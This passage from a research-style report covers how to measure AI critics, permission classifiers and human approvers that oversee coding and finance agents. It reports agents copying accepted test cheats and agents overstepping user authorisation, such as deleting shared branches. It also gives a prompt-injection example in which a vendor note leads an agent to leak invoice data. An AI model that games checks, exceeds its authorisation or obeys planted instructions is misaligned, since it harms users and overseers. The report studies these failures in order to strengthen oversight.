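| Critics miss the same errors | Replace critics that duplicate others | Yes, with a small benefit |
| A critic favours its own model's answers | Use a critic from another family | Yes, with larger gains than self-checking |
| The automated check accepts a cheat | Run hidden tests before accepting work | No |
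| Agents copy an accepted cheat | Add a note that an audit reversed the acceptance | Yes; copying fell from 96% to 68% |
| Agents copy a rejected cheat | Remove it from the shared record | No |
| An agent cheats again on its next task | Give the task to a new agent that sees only the first one's notes | Yes; cheating was 39% instead of 70% |

Warnings from honest agents also helped, but their timing mattered. Vaid had an honest agent post a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already labelled it accepted. In a separate experiment with unlabelled work, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second. The harness should therefore deliver an agent's warning before it accepts the work. The warning's location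 may also matter, because a similar note placed in the record, above the honest agent's code, had almost no effect.

Telling agents to check one another more carefully can prevent some errors but leave others uncorrected. Li and colleagues studied how small models revise their answers after reading a peer's message. Models instructed to do a structured check before changing an answer kept more of their correct answers when the peer was wrong, but accepted fewer corrections when the peer was right. A company that gives its supervisor such instructions would need to measure both effects.

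## Which measurements show whether a critic is any good?

The right measurement depends on the critic's job. A critic that blocks actions needs both a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, because a critic that never blocks anything can still score high on accuracy. A critic that advises should fix more work than it spoils, and one that diagnoses failures should identify the step where the failure began. Tests with planted errors can overstate how well any of these critics perform. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports locating the faulty step in 90.86% of runs with planted errors but in only 27.06% of runs that failed naturally.

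### A critic that blocks or passes

A critic's catch rate is the share of errors it stops, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound items it stops. Its precision is the share of stopped items that are errors.

Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions and 50 of them are dangerous, a *prevalence* of 0.5%. The prevalence is assumed, but the error rates in the table come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a permission classifier for a coding agent. The full classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. Its fast first filter, used alone, would miss 6.6% of dangerous actions and block 8.5% of harmless ones.

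| Checker | Dangerous actions caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full classifier | about 41 | 9 | 40 | 51% | 99.5% |
| Fast filter | about 47 | 3 | 846 | 5% | 91.5% |
| Allow everything | 0 | 50 | 0 | – | 99.5% |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. The full classifier has the same accuracy as no check at all, and the filter has the lowest, although it catches the largest number of dangerous actions. Accuracy depends mostly on how the harmless actions are handled, because there are 9,950 of them and only 50 dangerous ones.

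Precision also depends on how common dangerous actions are, even if the critic stays the same. With 5 dangerous actions in 10,000, the full classifier's precision falls to about 9%, and with 500 it rises to about 92%. Precision measured on a test in which half the cases are bad is therefore a poor guide to precision in a workflow where errors are rare.

The choice between the two checkers depends on how much harm a missed action would do and how long false alarms take to clear. The filter catches about five more dangerous actions and raises about 806 more false alarms, or roughly 155 for each extra catch. If a person needs a minute to clear each one, each extra catch takes about two and a half hours of work. That is worth doing to prevent the deletion of a production database, but not of a temporary file.

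A low false-alarm rate can simply mean that a critic rarely objects. Wang and colleagues tested a small language model as a judge of mathematics and programming work. It wrongly flagged at most 0.67% of clean cases, but it missed 39% of the planted errors in mathematics and 55% in programming. Their own screen caught more than 91% of such errors, with false-alarm rates of 4.00% and 6.67%.

Accuracy can make a poor critic look good when most runs fail. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) asked a language model whether agents had completed tasks for simulated airline and retail customers, and it called 99% of the runs failures. Of the 660 runs, 596 had failed, so a judge that always answered "failure" would be about 90% accurate. The researchers therefore also used the probability the model gave to its verdict to calculate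 how often a failed run was rated more suspect than a successful one. This measure, the AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and the judge scored 0.433, which is worse than guessing.

### A critic that advises

Advice can turn wrong work right or right work wrong. The *repair rate*, r, is the share of wrong results that become right after the advice. The *spoil rate*, w, is the share of right results that become wrong. If the worker succeeds on a share s of tasks without advice, then:

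net gain = (1 − s)r − sw

A company should measure both the share of wrong outputs a critic repairs and the share of right outputs it spoils. Suppose a critic repairs 30% of wrong invoices and spoils 2% of right ones. If the workers get 800 of 1,000 invoices right, the critic repairs 60 and spoils 16, a net gain of 44. If they get 950 right, it repairs 15 and spoils 19, a net loss of four. The company should therefore recalculate the gain whenever it installs a better worker model.

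Dividing the extra cost by the extra successes shows whether a gain is worth the money. At five cents an invoice, the critic in the first case costs $50 for 44 additional correct invoices, or $1.14 each. The same calculation helps decide when to stop adding review. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on repeated review, a second round cost about $4.80 for each additional task solved. Allowing up to four rounds instead of two cost about $32 per additional task, and the gain was so small that it could easily be chance.

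Measuring the two rates requires running the same tasks with and without the critic. Agents' results vary from run to run, so some wrong answers would become right on a second attempt even without the critic. In a third set of runs, the agent reaches the point where the critic would have commented and continues without advice. These runs show how many of the changes are due to chance.

### A critic that finds where a run went wrong

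Researchers call this task *failure attribution*. It usually aims to find the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake passed into the final answer. The decisive error is the misreading, even though the wrong answer also appears in later steps.

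*Step-level* accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the critic names exactly the right step. *Agent-level* accuracy requires only the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent-level accuracy is coarser, because an agent may act many times in a run and a critic can name the right agent but the wrong step. Agent-level accuracy is enough to decide which worker needs new instructions, but repairing a failed run requires knowing the step.

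The best-known benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 natural failures in two parts. When it appeared in 2025, its authors reported step accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% on the two parts. Its successor, Who&When Pro, uses planted errors. Guo and colleagues' method first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, then checks whether it used them correctly, and finally picks the decisive error from the whole run. It had the best or equal-best step accuracy of eight methods that they ran on the same model:

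| Benchmark and agent system | Kind of failure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Planted | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Planted | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Planted | 65.4% | 65.4% |

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, report beating the previous best step accuracy on Who&When by 3.45 points on the hand-crafted part and 4.40 points on the other. The hand-crafted part has 58 runs, so the 3.45-point gain is equivalent to two runs. According to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), all the benchmark's failures come from agents built on GPT-4o, and current agents may fail in different ways.

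Scores can also differ because researchers count correct guesses differently. *DeFA* (2026) reports exact matches alongside guesses within one or three steps of the correct step. Allowing a three-step error is helpful for long runs, but in a six-step run, a critic that always named the third step would always be counted as correct.

TRAIL, another benchmark, marks every error in a run instead of only the decisive one, and contains 841 errors across 148 runs. Its *joint accuracy* requires the critic to identify both the location and the type of an error correctly. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes this as the share of the critic's reported errors that match a marked one (a form of precision). *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) treats it as the share of marked errors that the critic found (a catch rate). A critic that reported errors everywhere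 would score low on the first measure and high on the second, so TRAIL scores from different papers may not be comparable.

Evaluations should report how often a critic abstains separately from how often its answers are right. *DataTrace* (2026) tests whether models can trace a data error to its source. GPT-5-mini declined to name a cause in 60% of cases and was exactly right in 88% of the rest, so it found the cause in about 35% of all cases. A company can use the 88% to judge how far to trust an answer and the 60% to estimate how often someone else will have to investigate.

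### What planted errors can and cannot measure

Planting errors gives a tester many cases with known answers. *ReCast* (2026) explains how 12,326 failures were produced for Who&When Pro by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. *TRACE* records each planted fault in a form that a program can check. For the outdated invoice procedure, the record lists the wrong threshold, the correct threshold, the policy document that proves which is correct, an invoice that triggers the fault, and the later steps at which the agent is expected to go wrong. A company could do the same with copies of old invoices by changing an amount, an account number or a goods receipt.

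Planted errors may carry traces that natural errors lack. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting classifier that read each step's reasoning alone, so it could not compare a claim with what had happened earlier. It still picked the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system in Who&When Pro and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, picked the faulty step in 58.8% of the first system's runs.

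Runs from that first system contained a second clue to the planted error's location. The agent stopped writing out its reasoning after the error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right in 310 of the 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored 99.7% to 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was, those models lost between 31 and 99 points. The three models tested without this training lost at most 9 points.

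This may help explain the gap in Duan and colleagues' results. Their method also ranks steps by words and fragments of words, and more than half of their planted failures come from the larger of those two agent systems. But there are other reasons for the gap. Runs with planted errors averaged about six candidate steps, compared with 27 for runs with natural errors, and the method had 6,257 planted failures to learn from but only 218 natural ones.

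The ranking of critics can depend on the mix of planted and natural errors. On a third benchmark, Xu and Gao's word-counting classifier and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3% overall, but the classifier led on planted errors, 65.7% to 48.1%, and GPT-4.1 led on natural ones, 54.5% to 20.0%. A company should therefore report the two groups separately and give more weight to the natural errors.

Natural failures can have misleading patterns too. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on their collection of failures. Most of those agents had given up, and by convention the label marks the point where they did so. When the researchers replayed the runs, only 66 of 596 failures contained a step that had made success impossible, and on those the rule did little better than chance. They recommend subtracting the accuracy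 of the best such rule from a critic's score:

lift = critic's accuracy − accuracy of the best rule that ignores the content

If the last-step rule scores 80%, a critic with 82% has a lift of two points.

### A supervisor

A test can score three of a supervisor's decisions separately: which worker gets the next job, whether to accept the result, and when to call a person.

To measure *routing*, a tester can keep the workers the same and replace only the part that chooses among them. Wang and colleagues did this on two sets of tasks, combining research ideas and using software tools. With their router, the system succeeded on 75.33% of the first set and 66.29% of the second, compared with 26.67% and 38.43% with a fixed rule. When they hid the workers' results from the router, success fell to about 57% on both sets. The workers could still read one another's results and the number of model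 calls barely changed, so the drop came from worse routing choices.

*Correct rejection* means sending back wrong results and accepting sound ones, so the catch rate and the false-alarm rate also apply to supervisors. Because a supervisor also decides what happens after a rejection, a third measurement is needed, the share of rejected results for which the replacement was right. Without it, a supervisor could score perfectly on the first two while reassigning the work to a worker that repeats the mistake.

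*Timely escalation* is the share of cases needing a person that reach one before the harm is done. Suppose 100 invoices need a procurement review and the supervisor escalates 90 of them, 15 after the payment has gone out. It escalated 90% of the cases, but only 75% in time. The tester should also count unnecessary escalations, or a supervisor could score 100% by escalating everything. *CatchBench* (2026) deals with this by setting a limit on false alarms for critics that watch a run in progress. The benchmark on which GPT-4.1 tied with the word-counting classifier also tests timing. It reveals a run one turn at a time, and the critic's first alarm must name the turn where the failure began. DeepSeek V4 Pro did this in 60.7% of 163 failures.

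### The whole system

A company also needs to know how much work it can leave to the agents and still be right often enough. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a method that answers this in three stages:

1. The company defines success and sets the reliability it requires. The agents then work through a first set of cases, and each result carries a signal such as the agent's stated confidence.
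2. The company chooses a threshold for that signal. Results above it go through without a person, and the rest go to a reviewer. The best threshold sends the fewest cases to reviewers while meeting the target with a safety margin.
3. The company freezes the threshold and applies it to new cases. The system qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target.

If c is the share of cases handled without a person, a is the success rate on those cases and a_h is the success rate on reviewed cases, then:

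reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × a_h

Freezing the threshold matters because a threshold chosen to fit one set of cases usually looks better on that set than on the next.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 audits of hospital records, such as checking whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. They used half the cases to choose each threshold and the other half to test it. The target was 76%.

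| System | Accuracy with no review | Handled without a person | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 70.4% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 60.8% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 89.1% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. GLM-5.2 seemed to need the least review, and its estimate was just above the target, but the evidence was too weak to qualify it. Gemini used only five different confidence values, and no threshold worked except reviewing everything.

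Comparisons at a single target are rough because a threshold can only move in jumps. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its own answers better than MiniMax-M3 ranked its own, but it needed almost twice as much review because its nearest usable threshold far overshot the target.

The largest weakness is that no reviewer took part. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, so no system in the test could exceed 90%. They also calculated that reviewers would have to be right 67.7% of the time for Sonnet 5 to qualify and 80.5% of the time for GPT-5.4. A company that wanted 99% of its payments to be right would first have to measure how accurate its reviewers are.

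A company could use a critic's score as the signal instead of the agent's own confidence, and then judge the critic by how much human review it saves at the same reliability.

### Who decides what counts as an error?

Every rate above depends on knowing which work was really wrong. The bank's ledger can show whether a payment went out twice, but people have to judge whether an action went beyond what a user had authorised, and they disagree.

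Raw agreement hides this when errors are rare. Suppose two members of staff each label 1,000 actions, each marks ten as dangerous, and they share only five of those ten. They agree on 99% of the actions. Chance alone would produce 98.02% agreement, so the corrected figure is:

(0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.49

A score of 1 means perfect agreement. A critic's catch rate on these actions depends heavily on whose labels the tester uses, so it is better to have two people label each case independently and report the disputed cases separately.

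Labelling by hand is slow, and many companies use a language model as the judge. Its mistakes distort the result, but a tester who knows its catch rate C and false-alarm rate F can correct for them:

true error rate = (share flagged − F) / (C − F)

Suppose a critic has passed 1,000 draft payments, and a judge then flags 60 of them as wrong. If the judge catches 95.33% of wrong drafts and mistakenly flags 4.00% of correct ones, the rates Wang and colleagues measured for their screen on mathematics, the true error rate is (0.06 − 0.04) / (0.9533 − 0.04), or about 2.2%. The critic therefore let through about 22 wrong drafts, and most of the judge's 60 flags were false alarms.

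The corrected estimate is only as accurate as the two rates behind it. If the judge's false-alarm rate were 5%, the estimate would fall to about 11 wrong drafts. If the judge caught only half of the errors the critic missed, the estimate would rise to about 43. That is plausible, because those errors are the hard ones. The company should therefore measure the judge against human labels on its own drafts, including some that the critic passed.

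### How much 52 cases can show

Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed about nine of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 30%. If 50 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier might therefore miss between five and 15. The fast filter's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs. Repeating a test on the same cases reduces the effect of random variation in the critic's answers, but it doesn't test the critic on new kinds of dangerous action.

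The 52 cases may also be unrepresentative. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing.

Artificial cases are easier to collect. The full classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to send private data to outsiders, with an interval of about 4% to 7%. This estimate is more precise than the one from the 52 cases, but it covers deliberate leaks, whereas those cases involved agents that went too far while trying to help.

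A critic that missed none of the 52 errors in a small test could still have a true miss rate of nearly 6%. To measure a miss rate near 17% to within five percentage points, a company would need about 217 real dangerous actions. If one action in 200 is dangerous, it would have to label roughly 43,000 actions to find that many.

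## Do human approvers catch the errors that reach them?

Human approvers miss many of the errors that reach them. In a controlled study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), professional testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. In two smaller experiments where bad requests were common, people stopped between a third and three-quarters of them. Approvers seem to do better when a request shows the action's consequences, but there is little evidence that most other remedies work.

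### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused the command 143 times. Anthropic's permission classifier, which the next section covers, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts give this breakdown:

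| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using the testers as well as the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed were also harder for people to catch.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop looks like *habituation*, the decline in attention as a person sees many similar requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner and may be less careful from the start. Unless the command appeared at a random point, some of the drop could come from having more of these testers in the later group.

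The overall result may also understate how careful people are in their own work. The testers had no stake in the code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and people might miss subtler mistakes more often. Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, and published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. It gives no false-alarm rates from the study for the testers or the classifier.

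These objections make 13.6% a poor estimate for other workplaces, but they probably don't reverse the finding. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 12% to 16%. Even if the true rate were three times as high, people would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Unlike the testers, these users had a stake in the results, but they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work.

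### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users don't accept everything the agent proposes. They approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

Neither figure measures the share of errors that approvers catch. Both careful and careless review can produce a high approval rate. If one command in 200 is dangerous, a perfect approver would allow 99.5% of commands, and someone who never read them would allow 100%. People may also reject an error-free plan because they prefer another approach or want to add a requirement.

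Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

### How 400 reviewers changed over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied people who repeatedly reviewed coding agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people during 2025, divided into tenths by each reviewer's experience.

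Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on the code fell by 22%. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approval rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. While 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so.

Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations:

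- **Date:** in a model that included both experience and date, approval rose with experience and barely changed with the date.
- **Size:** the median size of the pull requests stayed about the same.
- **General leniency:** in the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July.

The main alternative to habituation is that the agents' code improved. All four main agents received updates during the year, and the study did not measure code quality. Yu and colleagues consider habituation more likely because comments fell as approvals rose, but better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. Controlling for the date does not rule out improved code, because reviewers who also assign work to agents may learn to write clearer instructions and so get better code as they gain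 experience.

The study therefore shows that approval rises with experience, but not that more faulty code gets through. Testing for this would require knowing which pull requests contained errors.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not significant.

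Developers reviewed some types of action more closely than others. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21% often approved without close review, compared with 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show the exact lines that changed, were stricter about four of the seven types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Approving a command is harder because the developer has to predict its effects, often in the middle of other work.

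Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were unaware of any. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. Heavier delegation may explain some of the gap, since developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review the agents' requests less closely.

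The survey relies on self-reports, and a quick approval can be sensible for a familiar, low-risk action. It is still a reason to test the two skills separately. Someone in finance may reconcile the ledger meticulously every month yet approve a change of bank details without comparing the numbers.

### Automation bias

People relied too much on automated systems long before language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Under the EU's AI Act, human overseers should guard against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a payment for the wrong amount because the agent recommended it. In an *error of omission*, the person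 misses a problem that the system did not flag, such as a duplicate invoice that the critic overlooked.

Automation can also make people worse at supervising it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that as a system does more of the work, its operators lose practice and know less about what is happening, so they are least prepared when they need to step in. An employee who no longer matches invoices by hand may eventually fail to recognise a bad match.

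Measured rates of automation bias vary widely, partly because experiments define it differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants first identified an object themselves and then saw a recommendation. The share who switched to follow wrong advice was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These low rates probably don't apply to approvers, who usually see the agent's proposal before forming any judgment.

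According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see a system's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Approvers might therefore catch more errors if they entered the amount from the purchase order before the screen showed the agent's draft. Explanations of the recommendation are a less dependable remedy, because they can increase over-reliance unless they make the answer easy to verify.

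Rejecting a proposal should also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If approving a payment takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation, the form encourages approval.

Supervision can still work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. They were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they focused on the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page.

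### Fewer prompts

If agents asked for approval less often, people might read each request more closely and have less reason to switch the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more cases to a person can make a system less safe, because each request uses up attention. Let q be the share of dangerous actions that reach the person, and d the person's catch rate on those actions. If all other actions run unchecked, then:

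share of dangerous actions stopped = q × d

Suppose an approver catches 5% of the dangerous actions they are shown when they see every action and 17% when they get few requests, as in Anthropic's study. Asking less often then stops more dangerous actions if the requests still include at least 30% of them. This assumes that the number of requests caused the whole difference in catch rates.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this remedy with 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on actions that a model escalated, which included all seven that went beyond the task. A third group wrote rules in advance to allow, forbid or require approval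 for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| Design | Requests per person | Bad requests approved | Bad actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Ask when a model escalates | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Follow the person's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

Receiving fewer requests did not make people stricter. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved most of the bad actions they were asked about. The approval rate for that group is not fully comparable, since people saw only actions they had chosen to be asked about.

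A day of 18 actions was also too short to test the fatigue that builds up over 50 prompts. Some of the extra actions may have been welcome. In the first group, 30 of 34 people allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action lowers the group's approval rate for bad requests from 40% to 32%.

Software can also reduce approval prompts by reusing earlier answers, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue. A hundred quick approvals of a supplier's invoices are a weak reason to stop asking about that supplier. Running an agent in a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from other systems, can remove the need to approve many test commands, but not real payments, which have to take effect outside it.

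### Approval of the whole plan

A direct test found that people were poor at recognising flawed plans, although the 39% rejection rate makes plan-level approval look promising. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, including currency exchanges and flight bookings, to complete with an agent based on GPT-3.5. Three of the agent's plans had flaws. Among participants who could not edit the plans, only 3% to 21% correctly distrusted a flawed one, depending on the task and whether they supervised its execution.

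Letting people edit plans slightly lowered the plans' average quality, from 3.8 to about 3.65 on a five-point scale, mainly because people made good plans worse. Editing did help with one flawed plan that had put two currency transactions into a single step, which led the agent to skip one of them. The agent is now very old, and the participants had only a small financial incentive to be right, so the test is better evidence of people's difficulty in judging plans than of how current agents perform.

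Someone approving a plan cannot check details that emerge later. For example, an approver could reasonably accept the plan "Pay the invoice if it matches the order" before the agent finds a new account number. Plan approval is therefore more useful for correcting the agent's general approach than for checking a particular payment.

### A clearer view of the consequences

A request can look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with supplier invoices. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are approved, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains forbidden data.

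The researchers tested four displays with 80 volunteers, who each judged six sound requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Sound requests stopped | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
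| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence statement was associated with a further drop in unsafe approvals, but after adjustment the plausible range for its effect was from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. It did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two displays.

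If these rates applied to 1,000 payments, 50 of them wrong, replacing the short description with the consequence statement would stop about 15 more wrong payments. It would also stop about 55 more correct ones and add nearly five hours of review. That could be worthwhile for large payments. But the real catch rates would probably be lower, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe and people may pay more attention when problems are frequent.

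A consequence statement also depends on software that can find the consequence. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor missed about 11% of 120 violations.

A clearer display can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the paper's studies, people often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process was "reasonable". An invoice screen should therefore show the old and new account numbers side by side instead of a persuasive explanation of why the agent changed them.

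### Rotation and breaks

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one handles too many of an agent's pull requests. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest breaks and periods when people do the work without AI. Neither group tested whether these measures help reviewers catch more errors.

If habituation caused the decline in Anthropic's study, a break before the fiftieth prompt might prevent some of it. But testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so regularly rotated approvers would still miss most of them under those conditions. Rotation also has a drawback, because an approver who knows a supplier's usual prices and bank details may notice a change that a newcomer would miss.

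### Planted test cases

An employer can measure approvers' catch rates by occasionally giving them a request with a known error. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) proposes this for financial firms. The system intercepts the action in the test request, so it does no damage even if someone approves it. If the records show that people approve an agent's requests by reflex, the firm would have to classify the agent as more autonomous, even if its settings require human approval.

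*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. This also counts errors that never reach a person because the monitor didn't flag them. In the invoice system, the altered copies of old invoices used to test the critic could also show whether the approver catches errors the critic misses.

Anthropic's study shows that planted requests can measure attention, but not that they improve it. People stopped far more bad requests in the two experiments where 39% and 50% of requests were bad than in Anthropic's study, where there was one bad request per session. This hints that planting bad requests might improve attention, but the tasks and participants also differed.

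An approver who catches 13 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 41% to 85%. That estimate is precise enough to identify a group that approves almost everything, but not to rank individual employees. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed cases could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

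### Override rates and response times

Employers can also track how long approvers take and how often they reject or edit requests, as Hsu and colleagues propose. These records are easy to collect but hard to interpret without planted cases. Yu and colleagues suggest having a second person inspect the work after a long run of approvals.

Suppose an approver catches 80% of wrong payments and rejects 2% of correct ones. If 5% of payments are wrong, the approver rejects 5.9% of all payments. If the agents improve and only 1% are wrong, the approver rejects 2.8%, despite being just as careful. A falling rejection rate may therefore indicate better agents, a less careful approver, or both.

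Response times can mislead in the same way. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments fell, probably because requests waited longer in a queue. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took longer and stopped fewer unsafe requests with the full log than with the consequence statement.

Setting targets for response time or rejection rate would make both measures less reliable. An approver who must spend 20 seconds on each payment can wait 20 seconds without reading it, and one who must reject 5% can reject a few at random. An approval two seconds after a long request appears is still good evidence that the approver didn't read it, so response times are most useful for finding individual decisions that need a second look.

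## Can an automated check approve actions in place of a person?

An automated check can take over most routine approvals for a coding agent, and it probably prevents more harm than a person who approves every prompt without checking it. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. In tests from March 2026, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

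### One command's path through auto mode

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. It is now the default in Claude Code. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

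In auto mode, that command goes through four steps:

1. The harness compares it with the user's own rules and with a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches. Anything on the safe list runs at once, but the deletion is not on it. Auto mode also suspends any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs, because dangerous commands could then skip the classifier.
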